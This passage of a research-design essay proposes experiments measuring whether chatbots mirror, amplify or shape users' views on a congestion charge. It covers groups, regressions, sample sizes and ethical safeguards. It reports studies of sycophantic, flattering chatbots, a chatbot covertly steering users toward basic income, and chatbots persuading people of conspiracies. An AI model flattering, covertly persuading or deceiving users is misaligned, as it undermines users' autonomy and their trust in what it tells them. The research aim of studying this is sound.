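Other participants would read replies written for someone on the opposite side. If the chatbot's r is near zero, it tells both sides much the same thing, so supporters should react similarly to replies written for either side. If it mirrors its users, its replies to opponents argue against the charge, and supporters who read them should become less supportive unless they give no weight to what chatbots say.

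People who read only a chatbot's replies to someone else would be confused by responses to points they hadn't made. Researchers could also show them the other person's messages and tell them truthfully whose conversation it was. The comparison would still be imperfect, because readers and original users would differ in what they know about the source as well as in whether they took part.

No study of chatbot conversations seems to have used this arrangement in full, though several have used parts of it:

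- *Just the facts* replaced the conversation with a single message that responded to the participant's own reasons. The message kept about 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.
- *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the full paper on Hackenburg's study of 77,000 people, compared conversations with a static 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, so the message kept about 71% and 66% of the effect.
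- Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people charity appeals written for someone unlike them. An older, religious, conservative man might see a post aimed at a young, non-religious, liberal woman. One experiment found a penalty for mismatched appeals, and another found a gain from matched ones.

The single messages had no back-and-forth, but they also gave people less to read. The charity appeals involved no conversation. The closest counterpart to mismatched replies is Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot that gave random reports.

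### What to ask, and when

Participants should report their position and their certainty separately, both before and after the conversation. To track changes in extremity, researchers can use Kim and colleagues' measure, which scores a change as positive when a person moves further from neutral on their original side.

The test should measure behaviour separately from survey answers, because participants give up nothing by answering a survey. Caffier and colleagues let participants keep a bonus or divide it among the charities whose appeals they had read, and then made the donations. In the congestion charge experiment, participants could divide a bonus between themselves, a group campaigning for the charge and a group campaigning against it. The bonus should be larger than the 10 cents Caffier and colleagues offered, because few people would miss so small an amount.

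Researchers should repeat all the questions some weeks later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Measuring only on the day of the conversation would have overestimated the lasting influence by a factor of more than two.

### Recording and replaying the conversation

A chatbot can drift from the position it was instructed to take. Jiang and colleagues tracked the stances of both sides and found that a chatbot assigned to oppose its user had drifted to near neutral by the end. Researchers should therefore score the chatbot's position after every turn, on the same scale as the user's views. Language models can do the scoring, with precautions. *Advising or Convincing?* used two language models as judges, withheld which model had written each reply and which condition it came from, and randomized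 the order of the two ends of the scale. The judges' scores were within one point of each other 97.7% of the time.

The main analysis should compare people by the version assigned to them, even if the chatbot drifted, because users partly cause the drift. Dividing the gap between the two groups of users by the gap between the chatbots' scored positions then gives w. For example, the two defaults might be meant to be 2 points apart, but the chatbots' actual positions differ by only 1.5. If their users end up 0.3 points apart, w is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2.

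Researchers can also use the recorded conversations for a test that needs no new participants. They cut a conversation off at some point, change only the view the user expressed, and have the chatbot write its next reply again. They should repeat this several times, since the same input can produce different replies. The difference between the replies to the original and altered versions shows how much the reply depends on the user's view.

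For each task, Conlon and Schwardmann sent two versions of an opening message that stated opposite leanings. In its first replies, their ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the stated leaning. The figure was 29 points in full conversations, so most of the slant was present before the participant had responded to the chatbot.

Velez and colleagues instead kept users' words the same and changed the chatbot's instructions. They replayed 437 opening messages from conversations in which the assistant had quietly mentioned basic income, but told it to persuade openly. A model that predicts users' preferences scored the original, quieter replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Replays can therefore show how changing a chatbot would alter its replies, and perhaps their appeal, before anyone uses the new version.

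Nobody seems to have applied the method to long conversations with the user's view reversed. Reversing it at the second reply and at the hundredth would show whether r rises as a conversation grows. The hundredth reply would also be a good place to test Luthra's guess by removing the chatbot's earlier approval, as suggested above. The method works for only one reply at a time, because the user's next message responded to the original reply and may make no sense after a different one.

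### Groups, regression and predictions

The full design has six kinds of group:

| Group | What participants do | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Discuss an unrelated subject with a chatbot | Done in *Just the facts* and several other studies |
| Writing | Write down their own reasons | Partial test in *Just the facts* |
| Ordinary chatbot | Discuss the charge with an unmodified chatbot | Done by Conlon and Schwardmann, on other decisions |
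| Four set versions | Discuss the charge with a chatbot given a random r and c | Done for r and c separately, but not together |
| Same-view readers | Read the ordinary chatbot's conversation with someone on their own side | Proposal |
| Opposite-view readers | Read its conversation with someone on the other side | Caffier and colleagues did something similar with charity appeals |

To compare the groups, the researchers would estimate

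b1 = α + λ·b0 + a·T + d·T·b0 + e

where b0 and b1 are a person's views before and after, T is 1 for people in the group of interest and 0 for the control group, and e is whatever is particular to the person. The coefficient a is the chatbot's effect on neutral users. The coefficient d shows whether its effect depends on the user's starting view. In the control group, a one-point difference in starting views becomes a difference of λ points. In the chatbot group it becomes λ + d, so the amplification factor is

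g = (λ + d)/λ

Dividing by λ removes regression to the mean. Conlon and Schwardmann's regression works much the same way, except that it uses only which side a person leaned towards.

If λ = 0.8 and w = 0.2, both a and d should be zero for a mirror (r = 1, c = 0). For an amplifier with r = 1.5 and c = 0, d should be +0.08, which gives g = 1.1. For an independent source with r = 0.5 and c = −1, d should be −0.08, which gives g = 0.9, and a should be −0.2, which means neutral users turn slightly against the charge.

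A further regression, on the four set versions alone, estimates w directly:

b1 = α + κ·b0 + w·m + e

Here m is the position the program assigned to the chatbot, and κ is the effect of the person's starting view. Among people with the same starting view, only chance determines m, so w measures the effect of hearing a different position. The researchers can combine w with the r measured for the ordinary chatbot to predict that chatbot's g, and compare the prediction with the observed g. A large mismatch would mean the averaging model leaves out something important, such as selective attention to supportive replies.

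The table gives the results each account predicts for the ordinary chatbot.

| Account | Gap between sides | Neutral users | Certainty, compared with the writing group | Own conversation, compared with reading someone else's | Chatbot's reply when the user's view is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Same as control | Same as control | No higher | Little difference | Reverses |
| Amplifier | Wider | Same as control | Higher | Larger effect, especially in long chats | Reverses, often going further than the user |
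| Co-author | About the same on the charge, but new beliefs appear on related subjects | Depends on the ideas that develop | Higher | Much larger effect | Reverses, and the added claims change too |
| Independent source | Narrower | Move towards the chatbot's default, if it has a lean | Higher where it supports the user | Little difference | Changes less than the user's view did |

The gap alone wouldn't show whether the chatbot reflects users' beliefs or helps shape them, so the survey needs questions on related subjects, such as parking and public transport. If the gap widens even though the chatbot's replies are no more extreme than the users' views, the amplification probably comes from the users' selective attention.

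### How many people it takes

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 15.7 × (1 − ρ²)/d²

where d is now the smallest effect worth detecting, in SD units, and ρ is the correlation between people's answers before and after. The 15.7 gives the experiment an 80% chance (80% power) of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold.

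Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group without a baseline measure. A baseline that correlates 0.8 with the outcome reduces this to about 565 per group, because it explains 64% of the variation in the outcome.

A change in the gap between two sides is harder to detect than a change in the whole group's average, because each side contains only half the group and the errors from both sides add up. Detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people.

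| Effect to detect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift of 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 |
| Change of 0.2 SD in the gap between sides | 1,570 | 565 |
| Change of 0.1 SD in the gap between sides | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| Average shift of 0.04 SD, roughly what remains of 0.1 SD after a month | 9,800 | 3,530 |

The rows about the gap apply only if the correlation is 0.8 among people on the same side, and it is usually lower there than in the whole sample.

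If the two sides start 1 SD apart, as they roughly did in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, a g of 0.9 means the gap changes by 0.1 SD. To detect this, the control, writing, ordinary-chatbot and two reading groups would need 2,260 people each, or 11,300 in total. The four set versions need only about 800 more between them, because with w at 0.2, raising r from 0 to 1.2 should widen the gap by 0.24 SD, which is much easier to detect.

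Asking each person several questions can reduce the number of people needed below twelve thousand. With ten decisions from each of 1,510 people, Conlon and Schwardmann estimated the change in the gap with a standard error of 0.035 SD, which is small enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 SD. A conversation about one subject may affect how people treat the chatbot on the next, so the order of subjects should be random.

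Several baseline measures are better than one. Velez and colleagues collected up to six measures of each person's view of basic income before the hidden persuasion began. They also sorted people into blocks of 20 with similar views, trust and activity, and randomised within each block. Their estimate of the hidden persuasion's effect had a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without the earlier measures and the blocks, the standard error would probably have been nearly 0.04 for groups of the same size, so these steps improved precision roughly as much as quadrupling the sample would have.

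Dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment if one group loses more people, or a different kind of person, than another. In an experiment for *Just the facts*, 5.1% left during the debunking conversation, 2.4% during the unrelated one and 0.8% after the single message. Those who left the debunking conversation may have been the ones it annoyed. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unchanged, the conversation's effect fell only from about 13 points to 12.5. The same dropout would matter more in a test of small differences in g.

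### Trying it out on simulated users

Language models playing users are a cheap way to check whether each chatbot version stays at its assigned position, but a poor way to estimate w. Pohl and colleagues tested this by having six models each imitate all 391 of their participants, who had read three Reddit comments on each topic and then rated their views again.

When the models were given a participant's actual starting view, five of the six showed no significant overall lean in their predictions. But individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. The models' answers moved away from the starting view more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models mostly gave too few extreme answers. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to people's.

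When the models had to guess a person's starting views from demographics and personality, all six got both the starting and later views significantly wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn that a simulation of several rounds may become less accurate with each round, because every round starts from the previous round's errors. A simulated pilot could also lead researchers to make the real experiment too small, because people vary more than the models in how far they shift. People are also more likely than the models to hold the strong views that matter most for measuring g.

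A measurement of the chatbot can depend on which model plays the user. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared stronger and weaker models in this role. The strongest simulated user persuaded the chatbot 6.3 percentage points more often than the weakest when the chatbot started with no opinion, and 12.4 points more often when it had an opinion to defend. A chatbot with a firm default could therefore appear to have a lower r because the simulated user argued badly.

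### Checking what the instructions changed

An instruction to agree can also make a chatbot more flattering or more enthusiastic, and the agreement, flattery or enthusiasm could each affect users. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed and tested an eight-item questionnaire with 877 people to measure the three separately. Raters read a conversation and score the chatbot from 1 to 5 on statements about uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement ("Appeared excited to engage with A").

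In one of these tests, people rated chatbots that had instructions either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user:

| | Agreeable chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | 3.93 | 3.51 |

Agreement and obsequiousness changed by almost the same amount, so researchers using these chatbots couldn't tell which one affected users. In the proposed design, raising r should raise uncritical agreement among committed users while leaving the other two scores about the same. If obsequiousness rises as well, the researchers should rewrite the instructions before recruiting anyone.

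The scale can't replace the turn-by-turn record of the chatbot's position. A chatbot that repeats a user's view and one that exaggerates it could both get the top score for agreement, although only the second has an r above 1. The scale also doesn't measure whether the user was right, so a high score doesn't prove that the agreement was unwarranted.

People other than the participants should do the rating, because users often consider an agreeable chatbot fair. Language models can help rate large numbers of conversations. Three models reliably distinguished the agreeable chatbots from the challenging ones, but they gave the agreeable ones overall scores of 4.7 to 4.9, while people gave them about 4. Researchers therefore shouldn't mix ratings from people and models in one comparison.

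### Ethical limits

The versions with r = 1.2 deliberately exaggerate people's views. That is easier to justify for a congestion charge, on which reasonable people disagree, than for a false belief about vaccines or a suspicion about a relative. The researchers should also screen out people with a history of psychosis or mania, so the results won't apply to them.

Experiments that promote false beliefs need stronger protections. Costello and colleagues used undecided participants and a second, corrective conversation. They also told people when the chatbot had deceived them, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026).

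Each protection limits what an experiment can measure. If all the participants are unsure, they don't form two opposed sides, so the experiment can't estimate g. If a false belief is corrected immediately, the experiment can't measure whether it would have lasted a month, but leaving people misinformed for that long would be hard to defend. Follow-up surveys therefore suit questions of opinion better than questions of fact.

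Researchers can usually be open about their purpose without ruining the experiment. When *Just the facts* told some participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues also told participants in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, but didn't reveal the topic.

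Replaying existing conversations avoids most of these problems, because only the researchers read the new replies. It is probably the safest way to study how chatbots respond to delusions. Researchers should still get consent from the people who wrote the messages, since the logs can contain very private information.

### Harms too rare for an experiment

Even 12,000 participants would be too few to study severe harms. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. An experiment would need about 31,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of this rate. They would also have to be the kind of conversations people have at home, on subjects they chose themselves.

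Only companies have enough conversations for such a test. When a company plans to make its chatbot less agreeable, it could first give the new version to a random half of users and compare the rates of severe conversations between the two groups over several months. This would show how the change affects real users without making the chatbot more agreeable for anyone. The company should count affected people as well as conversations.

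Such a test also needs a way to respond when someone is in danger. Velez and colleagues' platform immediately alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could act. A company would need a similar system for both versions, and a rule set in advance for ending the comparison early if one version proved clearly more harmful.
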